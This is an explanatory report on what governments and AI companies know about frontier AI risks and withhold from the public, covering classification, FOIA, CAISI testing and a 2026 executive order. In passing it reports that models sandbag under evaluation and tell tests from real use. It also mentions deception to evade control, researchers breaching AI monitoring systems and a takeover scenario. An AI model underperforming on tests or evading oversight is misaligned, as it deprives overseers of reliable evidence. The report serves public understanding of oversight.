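# What government leaders know about advanced AI risks, and what is kept from the public

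## What do governments and AI companies know that the public does not?

AI companies test their most capable systems before releasing them, and several governments now run their own tests. Much of what they learn stays unpublished, so company researchers, government testers, ministers, legislators and voters often discuss the same technology while knowing different facts about it. This is usually called information asymmetry, which means that one party to a decision or debate has relevant facts that the others lack.

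The systems in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, uses the term in much the same way. "General-purpose" means that one model can write prose, program a computer and answer chemistry questions, whereas older AI systems each did a single job. An example from April 2026 is Mythos Preview, which the US company Anthropic withheld from general release because it could find and exploit software flaws.

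Warnings to government leaders mostly concern cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. A model that can find and exploit software flaws could help criminals or hostile states break into computer systems, although defenders can use the same skill to repair the flaws first. A model with expert knowledge of laboratory work could help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule this out through testing. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it.

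These descriptions are based on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England and drew on more than 100 experts. According to the report, the public evidence is robust for some risks, including those to cybersecurity, but the case for dangers that may come with future models rests on laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. An undisclosed test result could matter most for these future dangers, because the public has the least evidence about them.

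### Four kinds of non-public information

Some of this information is classified, some is unclassified but withheld by a government, some is proprietary to a company, and some is under a temporary embargo. These categories differ in who may release the information and how, though people tend to call all of it "secret".

Classified information is information that a government has formally restricted to people with a security clearance and a need to know. For example, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave US agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models cross that threshold. The public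 knows that there is a threshold but can't see where it is set. The official who classified information can declassify it, as can that official's successor, a supervisor or someone to whom the agency has delegated the power.

Withheld information is unclassified information that the government has not released. The June order also called for a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government early access to their models. The review framework, which sets out how this scheme works, was complete by August 1, 2026, but remains unpublished, even though the order uses the word "classified" only for the measuring process. The agencies that hold such a document can publish it at any time. If they don't, an outsider can request it and then go to court, and a lawsuit over the review framework is under way.

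Proprietary information is information that an AI company keeps private for commercial, legal or security reasons, such as details of how it uses its most capable models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists facts that companies should report, such as how long the models work without human steering and what share of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews. Companies publish some facts like these, but they choose which ones. Anthropic, for example, has reported that Mythos Preview made its staff about four times as productive on average. In 2024, according to figures that Bommasani and colleagues cite, major developers scored an average of 31% on an index of openness about how they reduce risks, and 15% on openness about the effects of their models in use.

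The law can require companies to give regulators some proprietary information without making it public. California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to describe to regulators how they have used their models. The government can then withhold this information from the public. Otherwise, proprietary information comes out less predictably, when an employee blows the whistle or a lawsuit reveals internal documents.

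Embargoed information is withheld until a set date or until a certain condition is met. The standard case is an unrepaired software flaw, since publishing the details would show attackers how to exploit it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* says that once the company has validated a flaw, it privately tells the software's maintainers and gives them time to issue a fix. When Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, it left out the details of more than 99% of the flaws the model had found, because they were still unpatched. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of 629 repairs, about one in eight.

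Under an embargo, the finder of a flaw normally sets the timetable for disclosing it. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* policy, Anthropic aims to disclose the more serious flaws after 30 days and the rest after 45, or once a repair is out if that comes sooner, unless it sees a compelling security reason to decide otherwise. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets out that company's policy for flaws in other organisations' software. In June 2026, when Anthropic's stated limit was 90 days, the security company VulnCheck counted ten findings that had passed the deadline without disclosure. Outsiders could count these delays because Anthropic had stated a deadline, but proprietary information usually has no deadline for release.

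### US classification and the Freedom of Information Act

In the United States, the president sets the rules for classification. *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) set three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, for information whose disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Only the president, the vice president, agency heads and other designated officials may classify information in the first place. The information must be owned by the government, produced by or for it, or under its control, so a company's discovery does not become classified simply because it is dangerous. It must also fit a listed category, such as cryptology, weapons of mass destruction or the vulnerabilities of infrastructure. Officials may not classify information to conceal a violation of law, prevent embarrassment or restrain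 competition. They must set an end date, which is ten years ahead if they cannot determine an earlier one, or up to 25 years for more sensitive material, with longer protection for a few subjects. Under the ten-year default, a test result classified in 2026 would stay secret until 2036, when the model would be obsolete. A leak does not end classification. Anyone can request an earlier review, and in exceptional cases an official may decide that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage, but the order gives nobody a right to challenge that judgment in court.

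The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, gives the public a right to request records from federal agencies. *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (Barczewski, 2024), a legal overview for Congress, describes how it works. An agency normally has 20 working days to say what it will release. If it refuses a request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. Agencies can withhold records under nine exemptions. The most relevant to AI cover properly classified information, trade secrets and confidential business information, and internal memoranda that would show how officials deliberate. Agencies may choose to release exempt records, and since 2016 they have been allowed to withhold them only if they foresee actual harm from release or another law bars disclosure. They have less freedom to release company secrets, because a separate statute makes unauthorised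 disclosure a crime. An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists if its existence is classified. FOIA does not apply to private AI companies, to Congress or to the National Security Council, which advises the president.

### How one finding travels, and where it can stop

Suppose that researchers at an AI company test an unreleased model and find that it can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. At first, only company staff know this. Even they may not find out, because tests sometimes miss what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation. If the test does reveal the ability, managers still have to decide whether it is serious enough to report to anyone.

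Government testers, such as the US Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), are next to see a model. They carry out pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model's abilities and safeguards before release. In the United States, the scheme under the June order is voluntary and may not be read as a licensing requirement. A company may give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, under terms that include confidentiality and nondisclosure. The timetable depends on a planned release, so if the company intends to keep the model for its own use, the scheme sets no date by which the government should see it.

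The finding has to get from the testers to a minister or, in the United States, to a cabinet secretary or the president. The June order involves the Treasury, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and several White House advisers, but sets no rule for when a worrying result must reach that level. Classification further limits who can see the result. A health secretary who would have to deal with a cyberattack on hospitals might have no recognised need to know about a model that could carry one out.

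Legislators depend on what ministers choose to tell them, or on what they can press ministers to disclose. The June order does not require any report to Congress. Barczewski explains that agencies may not use FOIA's exemptions to withhold information from Congress, but that the executive branch takes "Congress" to mean each chamber and its committees. It generally treats a request from a single member like a request from any citizen. At least one federal appeals court has rejected that interpretation. The executive branch may still withhold information from a committee on other legal grounds, such as executive privilege.

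A legislator can also approach the company. Anthropic at first required organisations using Mythos Preview in Project Glasswing, its programme for finding and fixing software flaws, to keep their findings inside the programme. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* recounts that Congressman Josh Gottheimer wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in May 2026, while lawmakers were voicing concern that such limits could hinder wider defensive efforts. Anthropic relaxed the rule around the same time. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported that participants could now share findings with regulators, industry groups and the public if they followed responsible-disclosure standards. A company's contract terms, not a government secrecy rule, had held the information back.

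The public is the last to learn of a test result. A legislator who hears of it in a classified briefing may not be free to repeat it. If a citizen files a FOIA request, the agency may claim several exemptions at once, arguing that the result is classified, that the underlying data are a trade secret and that the memo discussing them is part of internal deliberation. Earlier disclosure to Congress does not help the citizen much, since courts have often held that an agency can share information with Congress and still refuse it to everyone else.

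A company can also publish a finding directly, as Anthropic did in broad terms with Mythos Preview. The public may then learn of a danger as early as many officials do, but it learns only the facts the company chose to share and has few ways to check what the company left out.

### The two gaps

AI companies usually know first and most about their models, so there is an information gap between company and government as well as between government and public. Discussion of official secrecy tends to focus on the second gap. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier AI labs have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". According to Bengio and colleagues, this includes the training data, the safety problems that came up during development and the results of internal tests. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than those they offer to the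 public. Independent scientists cannot rebuild a leading model to check the developer's account, because developing one costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Bengio and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including intellectual property and security, but add that doing so can also conceal problematic practices, such as training on copyrighted material without permission.

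Official silence is therefore hard to interpret. A minister who says nothing about a dangerous AI ability may be keeping it secret or may never have heard of it.

Developers know the most about their models, but they cannot reliably explain why the models produce particular outputs, and their tests are a poor guide to behaviour in real use. Outsiders sometimes find problems the company missed. Charnock and colleagues cite government testers in Britain and the United States who found ways around the safeguards of Anthropic and OpenAI. They also cite a researcher from the evaluation organisation METR who spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents and found new weaknesses. Governments can also know things that developers do not. Under the June order, agencies share their classified assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company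 may not learn exactly how its own model performed.

A company's private evidence and its public statements can differ for decades. Bommasani and colleagues recall that tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm from smoking while the companies paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, and that oil companies did something similar with their climate projections. They do not attribute the same motives to AI companies, many of which have called for transparency. The comparison is also imperfect because tobacco firms played down the danger of their product, while some AI companies advertise the danger of theirs. These precedents do not show whether a given AI company is understating or overstating a risk.

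Policymakers have to decide in the meantime, a predicament that Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve within months, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, but waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed. The report recommends no particular policy, and its evidence stops before December 2025, when the new reporting laws were too recent to judge. It attributes the dilemma partly to gaps in scientific understanding, which would remain a problem even without secrecy. A legislator who saw every internal test result would still be uncertain about what the next model might do, but would know which open questions the company could already answer.

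## What did leaders hear and say about AI risk before 2026?

Political leaders began to hear regularly about the risks of advanced AI in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT made the technology famous. Over the next two and a half years they met company heads, attended briefings, paid for research and gave speeches. This record does not by itself prove what governments "know", because whether someone told a leader about a risk, whether the leader believed it, and what the leader did about it are separate questions. A guest list or a letter can show whether a leader was told. Evidence of what leaders believed comes mostly from their own words, which politicians choose with an audience in mind. Orders, laws and budgets show what leaders did, but not always why.

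### The warnings of spring 2023

The best-known warning of the period is a single sentence, which says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which the San Francisco nonprofit issued on May 30, lists among the signers the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei) and two of the most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement carried weight because of its signers, some of whom were building the systems it warned about. It contains no probability, date or test result, so it gave government leaders no information that the public lacked.

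Four weeks earlier, on May 4, Altman, Amodei and the heads of Microsoft and Google had gone to the White House to meet Vice President Kamala Harris and senior officials, including the national security adviser. President Joe Biden dropped in. He had already experimented with ChatGPT, according to The Express Tribune. The Associated Press reported that he told the executives he hoped they could "educate us" and that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger".

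The White House's *Readout of White House Meeting with CEOs on Advancing Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values. Officials and executives also discussed how companies could be more open with policymakers, how to test AI systems and how to protect them from attack. The readout doesn't mention extinction or loss of control, but the White House wrote it for publication, so someone may have raised them anyway. In July, Biden brought seven companies to the White House, where they made voluntary promises to test their models before release and to share information about risks with governments.

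Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had a more explicit exchange when he met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei on May 24. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists existential threats among the risks they discussed. Company heads had raised the most extreme risk with the leader of a major government, and both sides had said so publicly, six days before the extinction statement appeared.

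### The first classified Senate briefing

Senators' classified AI briefing on July 11, 2023, was an obvious place for officials to share any alarming evidence they were hiding. Two days earlier, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer wrote to colleagues that they would hear from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies about how the United States was using AI to protect its national security and "what our adversaries are doing in AI" (Schumer, 2023).

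Schumer named the five briefers on the Senate floor the next day, in remarks that the Congressional Record (2023) preserves:

- Arati Prabhakar, director of the White House science office
- Avril Haines, director of national intelligence
- Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary of defense
- Vice Admiral Trey Whitworth, head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps
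- Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer

All five were government officials. Schumer said "roughly 70 Members" of the 100-seat Senate attended. Mike Rounds, a Republican who helped organise the session, told Fox News (2023) that 59 attended.

By the senators' accounts, the briefing was mostly about military uses of AI. Rounds said it covered US defensive uses and adversaries' capabilities, and "woke them up" to how much the military already relied on AI. Tim Kaine, a Democrat, said he left with a "more granular understanding" of what each side could do but was no more concerned than before. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said she felt good about the US position. Eric Schmitt, also a Republican, used the word "existential" when talking about military competition with China.

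Other senators left the briefing more worried. In The Hill's *Senators grapple with response to AI after first classified briefing* (2023), the Democrat Chris Coons said that he was "more concerned than ever" and that the Senate needed to legislate. Schumer called the briefing "a candid wake-up call", referring to how complicated AI was and how much work Congress had ahead. Several senators raised problems that were already familiar to the public. Elizabeth Warren and Martin Heinrich worried that chatbots produce plausible falsehoods, and Mazie Hirono wanted voters to know when a machine had produced political content. SiliconANGLE's *US senators sound slightly overwhelmed at first-ever classified briefing on artificial intelligence* (2023) adds that Kaine was concerned about the harvesting of personal data and Marco Rubio about jobs.

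Todd Young, another organiser, came closest to describing the dangers that AI safety researchers focus on. He told Fox News that AI could spread "the ability to produce harmful weapons or substances", though he thought it would mostly speed up existing threats. There was almost nothing about loss of control. The closest remark was a joke by John Kennedy, a Republican, who told reporters that AI could make life better and then added, "If it doesn't kill us first."

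Senators are not allowed to repeat classified material, so their remarks are an imperfect guide to what they heard. Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, gave no details. But Schumer's letter, the choice of briefers and the senators' accounts all suggest that the agenda was military. Markwayne Mullin described the session as "more of an introduction", pitched at "a 30,000-foot level". The government also had little test evidence of its own, because the Commerce Department did not create its AI testing centre until that November. Rubio was the top Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee and so saw more secret material than most of his colleagues. He said after the briefing that he did not yet know enough about AI to understand what Congress would be trying to regulate.

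Schumer had left the question of where AI was heading to another session, and he promised in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks Announcing The Third All-Senate Briefing* that federal researchers would explain it on July 26. Richard Blumenthal, who attended that briefing, told the Washington Examiner that the panel had discussed AI's "tremendous positive benefits" and the need to invest (*Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI*, 2023).

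Senators also heard that the extreme warnings were premature. On the day of the classified briefing, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, argued in the Financial Times that the most dystopian warnings were about technology at least one major advance beyond what existed.

### Bletchley and the Biden order

On October 26, 2023, a week before hosting an international summit on AI safety, Sunak announced that his government was publishing its analysis of AI risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. "I won't hide them from you," he said of the risks, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the "most unlikely but extreme cases" humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also quoted the extinction statement.

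He was careful to limit the alarm. Computer Weekly quotes him as saying that people did not need to lose sleep over loss of control "right now", and that some experts thought it would never happen. The intelligence agencies were also uncertain, writing in a passage quoted by The Herald that the difficulty of predicting advances left "significant potential for technological surprise". In this case, a head of government chose to release a version of an official assessment of AI risk, though the public cannot tell how much of the underlying intelligence stayed classified.

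Biden signed Executive Order 14110 four days later. Its reporting requirements relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies training or planning to train the most powerful models had to tell the Commerce Department about that work and how they protected it. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which let anyone with a copy run it) and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. Until the department set its own criteria, these requirements applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

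The order also described three abilities that made a model worrying: helping with weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Senators had barely mentioned the last of these in their July remarks, but by October it was part of a presidential order. The order gave officials a legal right to facts they would otherwise have had to ask for. It did not let the government block a release or require anyone to publish the companies' reports.

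The summit took place at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2. In the Bletchley Declaration, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They attributed substantial risks to deliberate misuse and to "unintended issues of control". The declaration committed its signatories to cooperate on research and policy but did not require them to regulate. Governments that signed could not easily claim afterward that they had never been told about loss of control. It is harder to judge how firmly each one believed in the risk, since diplomats write such texts so that everyone can sign. Harris, who represented the United States, acknowledged threats to humanity's existence in a London speech that week, but argued that harms already under way, such as a patient losing health coverage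 because of a faulty algorithm, could also be existential for the people affected.

### The Gladstone report

Gladstone AI, a small private company, wrote the most strongly worded document on AI risk that the US government paid for in these years. The State Department commissioned the company in late 2022 to study the national security risks of advanced AI, and it published its report in March 2024. It spoke to more than 200 people, including government officials, outside experts and employees of leading AI companies. Gladstone concluded that the most advanced systems could, in the worst case, pose "an extinction-level threat to the human species", either because people turned them into weapons or because their developers lost control of them. It recommended a new federal agency, a legal limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model, and a requirement for government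 permission below that limit.

Despite the State Department's role, the report carried a disclaimer that it did not reflect the views of the department or the US government. Officials had asked the question and received an alarming answer, but the government did not adopt the limit on training or the licensing system. Much of the evidence consisted of what interviewees believed, and some company employees spoke anonymously, so readers cannot weigh those accounts for themselves. The report does show that warnings from inside the companies were reaching the government through channels other than their chief executives.

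### The turn of 2025

Donald Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office, January 20, 2025, which removed the legal basis for the reporting duties. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*, the administration systematically dismantled its predecessor's AI safety work over the following year.

Vice President JD Vance made the fullest public case for the change on February 11, at an AI summit in Paris that was a successor to the one at Bletchley. Axios quoted him as saying that the future of AI was not going to be "won by hand-wringing about safety". *Transcript of JD Vance remarks at Paris AI Summit*, posted by the GitHub user lmmx (2025), contains the whole speech. Vance mainly argued that heavy regulation could kill a transformative industry as it was taking off. He also said that when a dominant company asks for safety rules, governments should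 ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He did not claim that new evidence had shown the models to be safe, and *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) notes that he acknowledged not all safety concerns "go out the window".

More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, the Associated Press (2025) reported, but the United States did not. Staff of the US AI Safety Institute, a testing centre the Commerce Department set up under Biden, were not invited to Paris. The following week Axios reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of new federal employees, though it was unclear whether officials objected to the institute's work or found its staff the easiest to dismiss. A former Commerce official told Axios that losing sight of the most powerful models would be dangerous in the long run. If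 so, deciding not to act in 2025 would also limit what anyone could tell leaders later.

In June 2025 the government dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained in a statement that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation, as Mitchell reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). In the same statement he gave CAISI the job of evaluating commercial AI systems and keeping them secure to national security standards. The government's testing therefore continued, and it later grew.

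### Vance and *AI 2027*

In April 2025, a small nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario of how AI might develop. In it, AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than people, while a US company races a Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, the AI kills humanity. In the other, the leading US developer slows down in time to keep its systems under control.

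Axios' *First look* (2026) states as fact that Vance read *AI 2027*. The evidence is Ross Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview that the New York Times columnist recorded with Vance in Rome and released on May 21. In the transcript, Vance never names the scenario. He says, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", and adds that he had not listened to that episode. Douthat had just described his previous guest as someone prophesying imminent doom from AI. That guest was Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, who had appeared six days earlier in Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). It is therefore a safe inference that Vance meant *AI 2027*.

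Vance told Douthat that he was "worried about this stuff". He feared that teenagers would come to prefer chatbots to human company, and he thought the world could discover "very soon" that "there is no cybersecurity" and that bank accounts were no longer safe. He was relaxed about jobs. He compared AI to the cash machine, which had not put bank tellers out of work, and agreed with Douthat that this implied a relatively slow pace of change. The scenario he had read describes very fast change, so it seems not to have persuaded him on that point.

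Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. He did not rule out a pause, and he treated loss of control as a serious question three months after dismissing hand-wringing about safety. Still, readers who hoped *AI 2027* would win support for a pause could see it as a failure, since Vance came away talking about the race with China. Nothing in the exchange suggests that he was drawing on secret information, and the source he cited was freely available online.

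### Being told, believing and acting

Biden has the most consistent record of these leaders. Executives briefed him, he spoke of enormous danger, and he issued an order that required companies to report. But the order also covered civil rights, privacy, jobs and much else, so it doesn't show how seriously he took extinction in particular.

The company heads had told Sunak about existential threats, and he told the public that loss of control was possible but unlikely. He responded with a summit and a testing institute, and said in his October speech that Britain would not "rush to regulate" because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. This response makes sense if he believed there was a small chance of a very large disaster and was unsure how to prevent it, but it would be strange if he had secret proof that the disaster was near.

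In the Senate, there was a different reason why action did not match belief. Schumer said in July 2023 that legislation would take months. The Senate AI Working Group, the four members behind the briefings, published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that found "broad bipartisan interest in AI", but Congress had passed no general law on frontier models by the end of 2025. Rubio had given one reason as he left the classified briefing. He accepted the need for guardrails, but doubted that national rules would achieve much if another country developed whatever the United States forbade.

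In a television interview in February 2024, Trump called AI perhaps the most dangerous thing out there, and gave fake videos of himself as his example. A year later he rescinded the order that required developers to report on their most powerful models. A politician can sincerely believe a technology is dangerous and still think regulation would be worse, or can be worried about a different danger from the one researchers warn about.

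The same gap followed Vance's May 2025 public remark about the cybersecurity danger. The administration began to prepare a formal role in vetting new models about a year later, after Mythos Preview had made the danger hard to ignore.

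## How do US officials examine models the public has not seen?

Well before the June order, a small Commerce Department office called CAISI was testing unreleased models. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies and has no power to demand a model. It announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. On May 5, 2026, it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

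### What the agreements allow

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements NIST announced in May in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* cover tests before and after a model's release, as well as other research. Officials have renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called them memoranda of understanding, which usually create no enforceable duties.

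Outsiders know little about the agreements' detailed terms. In August 2026, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to explain reports that CAISI had removed documentation about the agreements.

A test begins when a company gives CAISI's evaluators access to a model, often in a version with reduced safeguards or none. A commercial chatbot refuses many requests for help with an attack, so testing it would partly measure how often it refuses. With the safeguards off, evaluators can measure what the model is able to do. This gives officials an advantage over the public, because a customer who finds a released model harmless has tested it with its safeguards and can't tell how harmless it would be if someone got around them.

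Experts from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they comment regularly on the work through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The agreements support testing in classified environments, which matters most for subjects such as weapons, where a good test question may contain secret information. CAISI's feedback can lead a company to improve its product, but the company decides whether to do so.

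CAISI itself leads only unclassified evaluations. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says its evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on the list, although "such as" does not rule it out. If the evaluators keep to these examples, officials will learn more about whether a model can break into a network than about whether it would do so against its developer's instructions.

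### How many evaluations has CAISI published?

By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. CAISI's news list and older pages on the NIST site show only about eight public evaluations of particular models or model families.

| Model | Developer | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded version) | Anthropic, US | 2024, jointly with Britain |
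| o1 | OpenAI, US | 2024, jointly with Britain |
| Several DeepSeek models | DeepSeek, China | September 2025 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI, China | tested November 2025 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek, China | May 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai, China | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | July 2026, jointly with Britain |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai, China | after its release in August 2026 |

Only the first five reports had appeared when CAISI announced its total of more than 40 evaluations. CAISI may count differently, for instance by treating each DeepSeek model as a separate evaluation, but on any plausible count most of its work has no public report. Both reports on American models date from the Biden administration.

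In June 2026 the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, but CAISI continued to publish assessments of Chinese models. The Chinese models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and a university with enough computing power could repeat much of CAISI's work on them. CAISI has not published its test results for unreleased American models, and nobody outside the government and the developer can repeat those tests.

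### What a published evaluation contains

The assessment of Kimi K3 gives a fair idea of what the unpublished reports might contain. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. The evaluators used two main tests.

ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns points for each stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker hijack the target. Kimi K3 never reached that stage, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

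In the other test, "The Last Ones", a model attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. They cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders, that models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and that the network's designers had deliberately built a path for the attacker.

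CAISI also combines results from many tasks into a single scale. A gain of 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher should succeed about 91% of the time. The estimate for Kimi K3 is less certain than the others because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

This report includes American models for comparison. The evaluators had disabled their safeguards, so the scores show abilities that ordinary customers cannot easily use. But these models were already on the market, and the headline results give only an average for the best of them. The report shows that the leading American models were far better at hacking than Kimi K3 in July 2026, but it gives no information about the models CAISI had tested that were still unreleased.

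The published reports can also cover less than the government asked for. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish the results as appropriate. Khanna complained that recent assessments had reportedly left this subject out.

### Section 3 of the June order

The June order created a separate channel and gave the NSA the leading role. In May, CyberScoop had noted a Washington Post report of a "turf battle" within the administration over who should test AI models. Section 3 of the order's official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes the Treasury, the NSA and CISA responsible for building the new process. The Commerce Department is only one of those they must consult, through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention CAISI.

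Under section 3(a), the NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, Pentagon representatives before deciding which models pass the classified threshold.

The benchmark behind that threshold measures only "advanced cyber capabilities." A new model that was mediocre at hacking but unusually good at helping a novice grow a dangerous virus would fall below the threshold, because the order gives the NSA no biological test. The early-access scheme would then not apply, though CAISI might still examine the model under its own agreement with the developer and find the danger.

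The voluntary scheme in section 3(b) lets a developer give the government early access and ask whether a model still under development would be covered. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners, which would use the model to protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could benefit from access.

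The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release "to other trusted partners", though press coverage often treats them as a period before public release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, for example, describes access "for up to 30 days before they're released". The difference can amount to months. Suppose a company plans to give a model to selected banks on September 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the order, the government's access could begin on August 2. If the 30 days ran back from the public release, it would begin on October 2, a month after the banks had received the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to partners but withheld it from general release, so a count from public release would never have started.

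Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that gave officials a model two days before its partners would still be within the terms of the order.

Section 3(c) bars officials from treating the scheme as a licensing requirement, so officials who find something alarming in a model cannot use section 3 to stop its release. They can try persuasion or look for authority in another law, since the bar applies only to this section. Later in June, the government used export controls against two Anthropic models.

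Officials can sometimes persuade a company to make changes before it releases a model. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before it released its GPT-5.6 models that summer. The story does not describe the changes, so outsiders can't judge whether they addressed a serious danger.

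### The leaked review framework

The order left most practical details to the review framework, which the White House has declined to release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the August deadline. Outsiders know about the final version mainly from Axios' *Scoop*, whose sources were familiar with White House meetings with industry in early August. The account is second-hand, and officials may have changed the rules since.

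According to those sources, the framework covers only closed models, which customers can use through the developer's service but cannot download. The models must also have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but the framework doesn't clearly define either term. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the cyber benchmark in the order, or it could mean only what the NSA's benchmark detects. A developer could ask whether its next model was covered, but would struggle to predict this from the definition.

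The framework excludes open models, so if an American company intends to publish a powerful model's weights, officials get no early look at it under the framework, even though nobody can recall the weights once they are published. The framework also reportedly contains nothing that restricts open models after release.

The rules for handling models are stricter. During the review, the government would store models in high-security environments, limit which employees could use them and keep detailed logs of who had done so. These precautions would protect the developer's most valuable property and reduce the chance that a spy or a careless official leaks a dangerous model, but they would also limit how many experts can study it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, with no single office in charge. Axios could not establish which trusted partners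 would get early access, or whether foreign governments could be among them.

### Why the timing of access matters

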